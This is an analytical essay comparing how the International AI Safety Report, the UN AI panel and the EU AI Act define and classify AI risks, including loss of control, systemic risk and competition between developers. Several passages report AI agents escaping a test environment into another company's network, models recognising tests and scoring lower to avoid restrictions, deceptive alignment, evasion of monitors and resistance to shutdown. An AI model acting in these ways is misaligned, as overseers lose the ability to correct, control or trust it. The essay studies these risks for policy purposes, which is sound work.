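Intent is a poor guide to responsibility here, too. A firm that knew its agent tended to exceed its instructions, and used it anyway, did not mean to harm the supplier, but the harm was not just bad luck. The firm resembles the engineers who switched off the Uber car's emergency brake. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to decide who is liable for harm caused by agents, particularly when several work together. The United Nations panel warns that agents can cause loss without an identifiable human in the loop, and wants rules on liability and incident reporting to account for this.

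### How many pages each category gets

A category's length is a rough measure of its weight in the report. It can be calculated from the contents pages by subtracting the category's first page number from that of the next part.

| | Interim edition, 2024 | First full edition, 2025 | Second full edition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 6 pages (27%) | 26 pages (30%) | 26 pages (51%) |
| Malfunctions | 7 pages (32%) | 22 pages (25%) | 13 pages (25%) |
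| Loss of control, within malfunctions | 3 pages (14%) | 10 pages (11%) | 8 pages (16%) |
| Systemic risks | 9 pages (41%) | 39 pages (45%) | 12 pages (24%) |
| All three categories | 22 pages | 87 pages | 51 pages |
| Average for a single risk | 1.7 pages | 6.7 pages | 6.4 pages |

Systemic risks took the most space in the first two editions, and malicious use took more than half in the third, published in 2026. Loss of control never had a large share, but it was only one of thirteen risks in the first two editions and one of eight in the third. It got more pages than the average risk in every edition: 3 against 1.7, 10 against 6.7, and 8 against 6.4.

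Loss of control also has one of the longest sections in each edition, though not by enough to dominate the report. In the 2024 interim edition, its section and the one on the labour market were the longest, at three pages each. In 2025 its 10 pages were second only to the environment's 11. In 2026 it had the longest section, but three of the four malicious uses and human autonomy were only a page behind. Its section was about 1.8 times the average length in 2024, 1.5 times in 2025 and 1.3 times in 2026.

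### The narrower scope of 2026

Malicious use takes up 26 pages in both the 2025 and 2026 reports. Its share of the risk chapter jumped because the rest of the chapter became shorter.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues limited the Report to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They say they narrowed the scope partly to complement the work of the UN panel.

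Those four topics took up 29 pages in 2025: 11 on the environment, 8 on bias, and 5 each on privacy and copyright. Two other systemic risks, the global divide in AI research and market concentration, also lost their own sections, which had filled another 9 pages. Some of this material survives elsewhere in the 2026 edition, where the labour market section, for instance, discusses how AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In a foreword to that edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says the report also reviews the concentration of power, but the risk chapter has no section on that.

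Removing the same six sections from the 2025 edition leaves 49 pages, of which malicious use has 26, or 53%. Its actual share in 2026 was 51%, so the narrower scope is enough to explain the whole increase from 30% in 2025. Removing only the four topics that the writers named would have raised the share to 45%.

Loss of control's share of the pages in the three categories rose from 11% to 16% between 2025 and 2026, although its section became two pages shorter. Among the seven risks with sections in both editions (the four malicious uses, reliability, loss of control and the labour market), its share fell slightly, from 20% to 18%. The labour market section shrank more, from 9 pages to 5.

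The word "emerging" does not separate the kept topics from the dropped ones very cleanly. In the 2025 edition, Bengio listed the well-established harms: scams, sexual images made without consent or showing children, biased outputs, unreliable systems and privacy violations. Bias and privacy lost their sections in 2026, while the others stayed. Bengio and colleagues also note that many tools for making harmful fake content are free or cheap and require no technical skill, so a scam that uses one may depend little on the most advanced models. Fake content could be called emerging because it keeps getting harder to detect as models improve, but researchers were also still finding subtler forms of bias.

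### What the page count cannot show

The count is accurate only to about a page, because sections can begin partway down one. An error of one page matters much more for a 3-page section than for a 26-page category. Layout also affects the count. The 2026 section on fake content gives most of a page to four pictures of the same imaginary lecture, made by successive image generators to show their improvement. The pictures are useful evidence, but they take up as much room as several paragraphs of argument.

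The length of a section does not show how dangerous a risk is, and a short section could be more alarming than a long one. Bengio and colleagues state that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it requires action from governments. A section may be long because researchers have gathered a lot of evidence, or because they disagree and the writers have to explain both sides. Disagreement partly explains the length of the section on loss of control. In the interim edition, much of its three pages covers why experts differed and whether mathematical results about idealised AI agents apply to real systems.

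Material on a topic can also fall outside its own section. The 2026 section on loss of control deals only with AI systems that act to undermine control. According to a footnote, the gradual kind, in which people hand over too many decisions, is partly covered under human autonomy. An unknown fraction of that section's seven pages could count towards loss of control. The count also leaves out the chapters on managing risk, which discuss tests and safeguards that apply to loss of control.

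The method cannot show why the writers gave a risk as much space as they did. A section could shrink by the same amount because the evidence changed, a reviewer requested it, or the writers decided to leave the topic to the UN.

### The UN panel's seven domains

The UN panel released its Preliminary Report, which covers seven domains, five months after the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. UN News' *‘The science is here’* lists the domains as the science of AI and its trajectory; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and management, governance and reliability. Before these come eight findings that apply across the domains, on subjects such as the concentration of AI development in a few companies and the rise of agents.

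The United Nations panel separates harms that share a category in the Report. Sexual deepfakes of adults and AI-generated images of child abuse are both malicious use in the Report, but the panel discusses the former mainly under human rights and the latter under child safety. It places cyberattacks, another malicious use, under security, in the same domain as electricity consumption and electronic waste. The panel has no heading for malicious use. It lists the misuse of biology and chemistry by private groups among the gaps in the evidence, and leaves out military uses because the General Assembly restricted its mandate to civilian matters.

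Grouping by subject domain makes it easier to present benefits alongside harms. The panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. In mathematics practice, students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and those whose tutoring system gave only guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the ordinary chatbot's users underperformed, a problem that the guided hints largely reduced. An education minister would want to see all these results together. In the Report, the loss of skill would fit under human autonomy, but the better practice scores would not belong in the risk chapter.

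The panel is less consistent about causes. It calls sycophancy a "systemic risk" in one passage and an alignment failure in another, while the 2026 edition of the Report puts it under malicious use. The panel also describes agents that miscoordinate or collude as a source of systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues treat such failures mainly as reliability problems, and hence as malfunctions.

Loss of control has no section of its own in the UN text. The panel lists it with bias, deception and sycophancy as a prominent alignment risk in the domain on security, systems and the environment. A box on the hacking abilities of recent models fills more than half of that domain's three pages. Loss of control is also the first issue the panel lists about agents, and the panel notes in the domain on governance that reliable methods for keeping control remain underdeveloped.

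The panel's language is nevertheless stronger than the Report's. The panel says that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as people grant them more independence, and that existing oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems were improving but lacked the capabilities to pose the risk. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the February edition used evidence published before December 2025 and the panel could draw on several more months of evidence.

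## Loss of control as a kind of malfunction

The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" only for cases that people could hardly reverse, while the UN panel's newer definition also includes much smaller failures. The choice of definition affects how well the risk fits under the heading "malfunctions".

### The definition and its three conditions

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This excludes a case where a criminal steals a model and runs it, because somebody still controls the model even though the developer has lost it. It also excludes a case where an agent starts deleting the wrong files and its user stops it with one click, because control was easy to regain.

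The glossary and executive summary of the same edition keep an older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which Bengio used in 2025. The two wordings can cover different scenarios. Suppose people could stop a runaway system only by shutting down every large data centre for a month. The path to regaining control would be clear but extremely costly, so the scenario fits the newer wording better than the older one.

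Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require AI systems to have capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment environment that gives the systems the opportunity.

Loss of control would require several capabilities working together. A system would need to evade the people and software that monitor it, carry out long plans without help, and keep running when others tried to shut it down, for instance by copying itself to new computers. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough. Bengio and colleagues define each capability by what a system observably does, so deception means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

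A system could have all these abilities and never use them against its overseers, or have a bad propensity but lack the abilities to act on it. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, hack and ruin the professor. Nobody had intended this, but a chatbot that can only produce text has little means of carrying out such a threat.

The relevant features of the environment are how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Unlike a customer service chatbot, an agent with access to cloud computing might be able to set up new servers or copy out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

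In 2025, Bengio had listed only two factors, capabilities and their use, and mentioned the deployment context in brackets. Making that context a third condition assigns part of the cause to the people who decide where to use a system and what to connect it to. The conditions are not independent, however. Bengio and colleagues include environments where a system can gain access as well as those where it already has it, so a system that is good enough at hacking could create its own opportunity.

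### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

Someone could deliberately give a system a harmful propensity by instructing it to resist interference. Most researchers who study the risk worry more about misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment can arise during development.

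Goal misspecification happens when people give a system a goal that only approximates the one they have in mind. For example, developers often train models on human ratings because they have no direct measure of whether an answer is good. In one experiment, such feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In the 2025 edition, Bengio described a similar study of text summaries. The raters had little time, and the system's summaries became more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations that the raters took for real.

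In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is accurate but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always lay in the same place, so the agent earned the same reward whether it had learned to collect the coin or to go to that place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still navigated the game competently, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location.

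Better feedback should help with a misspecified goal, and AI tools can already help people rate answers more quickly or accurately. More varied examples should help with a misgeneralised goal. In the game, the obvious remedy is to move the coin around during training. According to Bengio, researchers have generally found that such errors decline as a system receives more feedback or a wider range of examples.

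Bengio also described an exception to this pattern. A dog scolded for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off it only while its owner is at home, and more scolding would not help because the dog already behaves whenever the owner is there. An AI system that can work out when people are observing it could, in principle, generalise in the same way and behave well only under observation. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. In early 2025 there was little evidence of how likely this was in practice, or that misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* has since identified it as one of the warning signs in an incident at OpenAI in 2026.

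A wrong goal does not by itself put a system in conflict with people. The agent in the video game never resisted anyone. The further argument linking wrong goals to loss of control is that almost any goal is harder to achieve reliably when an overseer might interfere. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, for example, cannot fetch any once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to make the switch hard to reach, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival.

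Some researchers have built mathematical models of this intuition. The models suggest that, if a system is capable and goal-directed enough, most of the ways it could generalise from its training would lead it to seek power or evade control. As Bengio pointed out, some of the key models assume that every way of generalising is equally likely. This is false because training makes some ways more likely than others, and researchers do not yet know enough about which. The models also assume that a system has a definite goal, although nobody can directly observe one inside a general-purpose AI model. The argument gives a reason to expect that a capable system with the wrong goal would resist control, but it does not give a probability.

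Misalignment is also distinct from loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will stay controllable, but that developers may also be able to control a misaligned system if their safeguards are strong enough. Misalignment is a defect that can lead to a loss-of-control accident when safeguards also fail.

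### Active and passive loss of control

In the scenarios described so far, the AI system itself undermines human control. Researchers call this active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people give control away. In the 2025 edition, Bengio described two ways the passive kind could happen. AI systems might make important decisions too quickly or opaquely for anyone to supervise them properly, or people might trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Competition can speed up either process, because an organisation that delegates less to AI than its rivals may fall behind.

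Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI system decide claims because it works faster than the staff. After some years the experienced officials have left, and nobody can work out why the system refuses one claim and grants another. The system has done what the agency bought it to do, and it has never hidden anything or resisted an instruction.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cover passive loss of control partly in the section on human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk. This is because they define systemic risks as those that arise from changes in human behaviour, organisations or social structures, rather than directly from what AI can do. The benefits agency fits that definition, and it is hard to point to any malfunction in its software.

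The fit is only partial, because the section on autonomy deals mostly with individuals. One clinical study found that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. This matters for passive loss of control, because people who lose a skill also lose the ability to check a machine that uses it. But the section barely covers an agency or a bank that hands over decisions to AI because its rivals have done so. Bengio and colleagues mention that weaker decision-making skills could impair human oversight of AI in critical sectors, though they call such wider effects highly speculative.

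Separating the two kinds can obscure how they are connected. An organisation that has stopped checking its AI systems has probably also given them wide access and permissions, which are two of the three environmental features that bear on active loss of control. Passive loss could therefore make active loss easier. The 2026 definition also does not rule out passive loss, because if a whole economy depended on AI systems that nobody understood, withdrawing them might well be "extremely costly".

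### Other definitions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of loss of control clear enough for wide use, either in writing about AI or in other safety-critical industries. It explains that this matters in law because California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies on the AI Act, also makes it one of the systemic risks that companies must assess.

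The EU code defines loss of control more broadly than the Report does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering to AI, compares the two definitions. In September 2026, the UN panel adopted another broad definition in its first thematic brief, which the UN summarised in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

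| Source | Who has lost control | What they can no longer do | How hard control is to regain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025 edition | Everyone | Oversee the system, and adjust or halt it | No clear path |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | Everyone | Influence the system's behaviour in a desired way, including halting it | Extremely costly or impossible |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Humans | Reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No condition |
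| Uuk and colleagues, 2026 | The developers | Reliably predict or steer the system | No condition |
| United Nations panel, September 2026 | Humans | Reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system | No condition |

An incident from the summer of 2026 counts as loss of control under some of these definitions but not others. During an evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents exploited weaknesses in the testing environment, reached the internet and entered the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. No human knew about or approved this, according to FAI's think tank commentary *On the Loose* (2026).

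Read literally, the UN definition covers the incident while it lasted, because people could not reliably direct or constrain the agents. The Report's definition does not cover it because, as FAI notes, the agents' weights kept running on OpenAI's own computers and people did stop the agents. The damage the companies disclosed was also limited. Scientific American reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets. In the Report's scheme, the incident is a reliability failure.

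The UN panel claimed less than its own definition would allow. In the press release, it says that the risk factors for loss of control came together in the incident. It does not predict a severe case, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

Loss of control can be treated as a matter of degree. Uuk and colleagues describe three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" is low on both counts, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. The Hugging Face breach would probably be a deviation.

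There is a good case for using the Report's narrow definition to prepare for the worst. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the definition suits incident management because it leaves only catastrophic or existential cases, which need a different kind of response. The paper builds its framework on the difference between control that is "extremely costly" to regain and control that is "impossible" to regain. Responders can still try to regain control in the first case, but in the second the loss is permanent, though it need not mean human extinction.

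The narrow definition works badly for a law on reporting incidents. An event would qualify only once it was ruinously expensive or impossible to undo, so regulators would not hear about failures that someone stopped in time. The broad definitions may include too much. Hardly anyone can direct today's agents with complete reliability, so an agent that ignores one instruction might count as a loss of control.

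### Faulty product or adversary

If loss of control is defined broadly, there is no sharp line between it and ordinary unreliability, and "malfunction" is a natural heading for both. The Report uses that heading but defines loss of control narrowly, which makes it look much less like the unreliability it is grouped with.

The main objection to classing loss of control as a malfunction is that a system pursuing its own goal resembles an adversary more than a faulty product. Uuk and colleagues concentrate on power-seeking systems because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. The difference matters for testing because a faulty product does not behave better when it is being tested, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower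 on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would bring restrictions. Repair is also harder, because if developers penalise outputs that evade oversight, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead.

Technical progress also affects the two risks differently. Bengio and colleagues find that AI systems have generally become more reliable and invent facts less often. But better planning and more convincing deception would bring a misaligned system closer to meeting the first condition for loss of control. A minister who saw error rates falling could therefore be wrong to conclude that malfunctions other than invented citations were also under control.

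The heading might also understate how severe loss of control could be. The 2026 edition's glossary describes a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, leading to harmful outputs or "operational disruptions". That is a mild phrase for a risk that some experts think could end in human extinction.

This second objection is weaker. The Report sorts every risk by cause, whatever its size. Bengio and colleagues mention extinction in the first key point of the section on loss of control, so few readers of that section could miss it. An irreversible event also need not be catastrophic. As Bengio noted in 2025, computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

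The argument for classing loss of control as a malfunction starts from human intent. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control unintentional on the part of the humans, not the AI. A human enemy chooses to attack, but a misaligned system gets its goal from a training process that a company designed and ran, as the agent in the video game did. Calling the result a malfunction keeps attention on the company, much as it would for a defective car. The label fits awkwardly when people free a system deliberately, which the Report's section also covers. Bengio quoted one founding figure of modern machine learning as saying that "we should not resist succession" by AI.

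Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the UN panel's brief treats the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight, and that this sidelines established rules on corporate liability. The criticism is partly fair. In its press release, the panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but its graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. The breach can be a failure of both alignment and oversight, and a company is responsible for its training methods as well as its network security.

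The other argument for the heading is that engineers already know a lot about failures in complex machines. In the United Nations press release, Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, says that fields such as aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have made dangerous systems manageable by reporting incidents, submitting to outside scrutiny and using several safeguards at once. Lu adds that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Incident reports would be less useful if an agent hid its faults, which an aircraft does not do.

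Engineering methods also do not support every use of the word "malfunction". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticised the 2025 edition from the standpoint of system safety, an engineering discipline that studies hazards in whole systems, including their operators, managers and rules. Its main complaint was that the Report confuses safety with the reliability of models. A reliable component can still contribute to harm, as when an accurate facial recognition system helps someone persecute a minority. A system can also be safe despite an unreliable component. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews get updated measurements and have training for sudden changes.

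Loss of control is a strong case for distinguishing reliability from safety. A misaligned system might do its daily work almost without error, so a reliability test would not reveal the misalignment. Such a system might also never do serious harm if people supervised it closely. If safety is a property of the software, staff and procedures together, then "faulty product" and "adversary" are both incomplete descriptions, because they cover only the AI.

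Dobbe also objected to the phrase "unintended harm", arguing that once developers know a kind of failure occurs, they can foresee it and are responsible for preventing it. Ordinary users often cannot spot the problem, and describing malfunctions in terms of users' good intentions could shift the blame onto them. This argument is persuasive for invented citations, which are well known in the industry. It was harder to apply to loss of control in early 2025, when experts disagreed about whether it could happen. Each documented incident makes it harder for a developer to claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

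The 2026 edition moves some way towards Dobbe's position, since its third condition concerns the environment that people create for a system. Its glossary also has an entry for systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding accidents caused by interactions between technology, people and their surroundings. But Bengio and colleagues still define an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. That definition excludes the people who supervise the system, even though loss of control means that their supervision has failed.

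## Systemic risk and competition between developers

Systemic risk is the last of the Report's three categories. EU law also uses the term, but mostly for risks that the Report puts in its other two categories, such as loss of control and AI-assisted weapons. Competition between AI developers does not fit well in either scheme, although it can worsen most of the risks in both.

### Three meanings of systemic risk

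In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system fails because its parts depend on one another. If a bank cannot repay what it borrowed from other banks, those banks may run short of money and fail too. A bank whose collapse hurts only its owners poses no systemic risk, however much they lose.

Bengio came close to this meaning in the 2024 interim edition, warning that several banks relying on one AI model might unintentionally make similar choices, which could destabilise markets. If the model advised all of them to sell the same bonds on the same day, the price would drop, the lower price would worsen the model's next forecast, and the banks would sell more. Buying from different suppliers might help less than expected. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses.

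The Report's own category of systemic risks covers harm from the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI, whether or not such links exist. In the 2026 edition, this means effects on jobs and human autonomy. For example, a thousand translators can each lose their clients to chatbots without one translator's loss causing another's. Earlier editions also included market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Of these, only market concentration depends much on links, because a fault in one dominant model can disrupt every organisation that uses it.

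The EU's AI Act applies the term "systemic risk" to individual models. It defines systemic risk as risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

The Report reserves "systemic risk" for harms that do not come directly from AI capabilities, whereas EU lawmakers reserved it for harms specific to the strongest capabilities. A model can therefore carry systemic risk in the EU sense before anyone has deployed it, but not in the Report's sense.

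| Example | Finance | Report, 2026 edition | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model helps a group make a nerve agent | Not systemic | Malicious use | Systemic |
| People can no longer shut down a leading model | Not systemic in itself | Malfunction | Systemic |
| Many banks rely on one model, and its error makes them all sell at once | Systemic | A "single point of failure", in the chapter on risk management | Possibly systemic, as a disruption of a critical sector |
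| Translators lose work to ordinary chatbots | Not systemic | Systemic | Probably not systemic, since ordinary models can do the work |

Single points of failure, the example closest to the financial meaning of systemic risk, had a section among the Report's systemic risks in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues moved the topic to the chapter on risk management.

### How the Bletchley wording reached EU law

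Lawmakers explained what they meant by systemic risk in Recital 110 of the Act, which is reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page. They wrote that international approaches had identified a need to watch for "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Governments had agreed on this phrase at Bletchley in November 2023, although the lawmakers did not name the summit.

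The rest of the recital lists bias and privacy, which the Bletchley Declaration discussed mainly in a separate passage on everyday AI, alongside weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. It also lists an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms an entire city or field of activity, which is close to the financial meaning of systemic risk.

A recital explains a law's purpose and creates no duties by itself. The duties are in the Act's articles, and the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act binds them either way. Independent experts whom the Commission had appointed led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which names four systemic risks:

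- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes attacks or accidents much easier or more harmful
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

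The Report does not class any of the four as a systemic risk. The 2026 edition puts loss of control under malfunctions and has sections on the other three under malicious use, though these leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. The Report separates malicious use from malfunction by human intent, but intent matters little in the EU list, where a single entry covers both a deliberate attack with a pathogen and an accidental release.

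The EU label determines how much work a company has to do. According to Georgetown University's research centre CSET, providers must always assess the four named risks and look for others. For each named risk, a signatory describes how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It also sets measurable risk levels, including at least one above the level the model has reached. The company can go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

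The drafters asked companies to consider other risks, including those to the environment, privacy and economic security and from the concentration of power. These overlap with several of the Report's older systemic risks, though employment is not among the examples. Such a risk counts only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Data centres also use electricity to run less advanced models, so a company could argue that the resulting environmental harm fails the first condition.

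A Commission press release, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, had a similar emphasis. It gave threats to fundamental rights and safety as examples of systemic risk, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

The experts who chaired the drafting expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the most advanced models. Under that approach, a model's legal status would depend partly on its competitors. If other companies released more capable models, an unchanged model could drop out of the category even though it would be just as useful to a hacker as before.

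### Where each edition discusses competition

The interim edition of May 2024 covered competition in its chapter on risks, where Bengio listed it first among four "cross-cutting societal risk factors". The others were regulators' difficulty in keeping up, the lack of transparency that makes liability hard to establish, and the difficulty of tracking how people train and use models. Bengio wrote that companies competing for market share might have limited incentives to reduce risks, and that governments might use lax rules to compete for AI companies.

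In January 2025, Bengio moved the topic to the chapter on risk management, where it became one of four "societal challenges". He expanded the discussion with more economic theory, a comparison with early airlines and an argument that reputation might restrain companies. He also warned in the executive summary that "strong competitive pressure" might lead companies and governments to give less priority to managing risk.

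In 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept competition in the risk management chapter as one of ten challenges, grouping it with unclear liability under "market failures". They wrote that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and that countries may face the same choice if they think others are not taking similar precautions. In the executive summary, however, they attributed the pressure to put speed ahead of safety to the "pace of development", without mentioning competition.

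Competition was one of several topics moved to the same chapter. The technical risk factors from the interim edition moved there in 2025, and the discussion of downloadable models followed in 2026. Even so, the chapter on risks in the latest edition has no section on why a company might release a model before it has finished testing it.

### How competition raises the other risks

Bengio traced the pressure on developers to their costs. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap. The 2025 edition put the cost of training GPT-4 at an estimated $40 million and of answering one query at a few cents. A company that gets ahead can therefore quickly serve much of the market, while the company in second place has to cover the same training cost with fewer customers. Economists call this a "winner takes all" market.

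Competitive pressure first affects testing. Testers need time to find out what a model can do, and they often miss things even when they have enough time. Users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release. A company that cuts its testing short leaves more of these discoveries to the public, including people who want to misuse the model. It may also miss signs of misalignment, so shorter testing can increase both malicious use and malfunctions.

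Competition can also lead developers to give AI agents more access and autonomy. Bengio observed that the main purpose of agents is to reduce the need for human involvement, which makes work faster and cheaper. If one company's agent asks for approval before it sends a payment or deletes a file and a competitor's agent does not, customers in a hurry may prefer the competitor's, which gives the first company a reason to remove its approval step. Prompt injection can do more damage when an agent acts without approval. Wider access makes it easier for a misaligned system to meet the third condition for loss of control, an environment that gives it the opportunity.

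A company that has fallen behind may try to win back software developers by publishing its model for download. Many more people can then find and repair the model's flaws, but nobody can recall the copies, and their safeguards are fragile. Researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI had not published for download, by training it further on only ten examples of harmful text. If someone did this to a downloaded copy, the company that published the model would not see it happen.

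Under the EU Code, one company's release can affect another's precautions. According to the European Commission, a signatory does not have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. This makes sense for any single model, because a thief could download the better one instead. But it also allows one company to end the security commitment for every weaker model by making a stronger one downloadable. The Code also requires signatories to evaluate their models with at least state-of-the-art methods, so a company that invents a better test raises the standard for its rivals.

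If one company dominates the market, many hospitals, banks and government offices may come to depend on its model, which creates the single point of failure described above. Governments may then feel unable to let the company collapse. Bengio noted that companies with this kind of protection may take more risks, although the evidence from other industries is mixed. Competition among several strong companies reduces this danger but increases the pressure to hurry.

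### A two-firm example

Careful companies might still test too little when they compete. Suppose two firms are about to release similar models into a market worth $100 million in profit. Each can spend $10 million on three more months of testing or release its model now. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one tests, the other reaches customers first and takes $80 million, leaving $20 million for the firm that tested.

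In a hypothetical example with two developers, an untested model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and a tested one has none. An accident does $500 million of damage. The firm responsible loses $100 million, its competitor loses another $100 million because customers become wary of AI products in general, and outsiders, such as hospitals whose computers stop working, lose the remaining $300 million. Each untested model therefore costs its maker an average of $10 million, the other firm $10 million and outsiders $30 million.

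| Expected result, in millions of dollars | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 40, B 40, outsiders 0 | A 0, B 70, outsiders −30 |
| A skips testing | A 70, B 0, outsiders −30 | A 30, B 30, outsiders −60 |

If only A skips testing, A earns 80 from customers and loses 10 on average through accidents, which leaves 70. B earns 20, spends 10 on testing and loses 10 through A's accidents, which leaves 0. If both skip testing, each earns 50 and loses 10 through its own accidents and 10 through the other's, which leaves 30.

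A does better by skipping testing, whether or not B tests. If B tests, A gets 70 by skipping and 40 by testing. If B skips, A gets 30 by skipping and nothing by testing. B is in the same position, so both skip and each gets 30, when each would have gotten 40 if both had tested. The combined result for the firms and outsiders falls from 80 to zero. Neither firm has to be reckless or badly informed for this to happen.

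In this example, a firm gains by skipping testing only because a three-month delay would lose it customers to a faster rival. Skipping saves $10 million in testing but adds $10 million in expected accident costs. These cancel out, leaving the extra $30 million that the faster firm earns.

The firms would test if their own accidents cost them enough. Skipping testing saves A $10 million and gains it $30 million in sales, so A's expected loss from its own accidents would have to exceed $40 million. If the chance of an accident is 10%, an accident would have to cost A more than $400 million, which is four-fifths of the total damage instead of one-fifth.

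Reputation might make up some of the difference. Bengio pointed out that releasing risky models could damage users' trust, so over the long term firms might invest more in safety than short-term competition alone would lead them to. In the example, this works only if customers punish the responsible firm very heavily. Courts could have the same effect by making the firm pay for the harm to others, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can do this for AI, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread among developers, the companies that build on their models and the users.

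The firms may also compete again with their next models. If A skips testing once, it gains $30 million. If B then stops testing too, A earns $10 million less on each later release than if both tested, so three such releases cancel the gain. A patient firm might therefore keep testing. But it would need to expect several more releases, which is doubtful if the winner takes most of the market. It would also need to know whether its competitor was testing, and developers keep many of their internal test results private.

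Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence about how well these work over the long term. In the example, if both firms promised to test and did so, each would be $10 million better off, but each could still gain $30 million by breaking the promise. The same calculation can apply to two governments deciding whether to require testing, if each fears that stricter rules would drive companies to the other.

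The figures in the example are invented, and evidence about real AI companies is limited. In 2025, Bengio found no direct studies of how much these companies invest in safety. The available evidence came from economic theory and from other industries, including early commercial airlines, some of which cut corners on safety procedures to keep their fares competitive. Theory also suggests that when being first brings a large advantage, the companies that survive tend to be the ones that took risks, so caution could become rarer even if no manager became less cautious.

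### A category of its own or a risk factor

The main argument for making competition a separate category is that it needs its own remedies. Risks are sorted by cause for the same reason. Better testing methods would not help A and B, since both already know how to test and choose not to. Their incentives need to change, through liability, binding standards or an agreement that each can check the other is keeping. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued similarly in 2019 for treating structure as a separate perspective on risk.

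A category would also make the problem harder to overlook when governments assign work, as Peter Kyle did in Britain. The EU Code has a similar gap. It lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, from hacking abilities to weak infrastructure security, but not competition between developers, though its drafters did not claim the list was complete.

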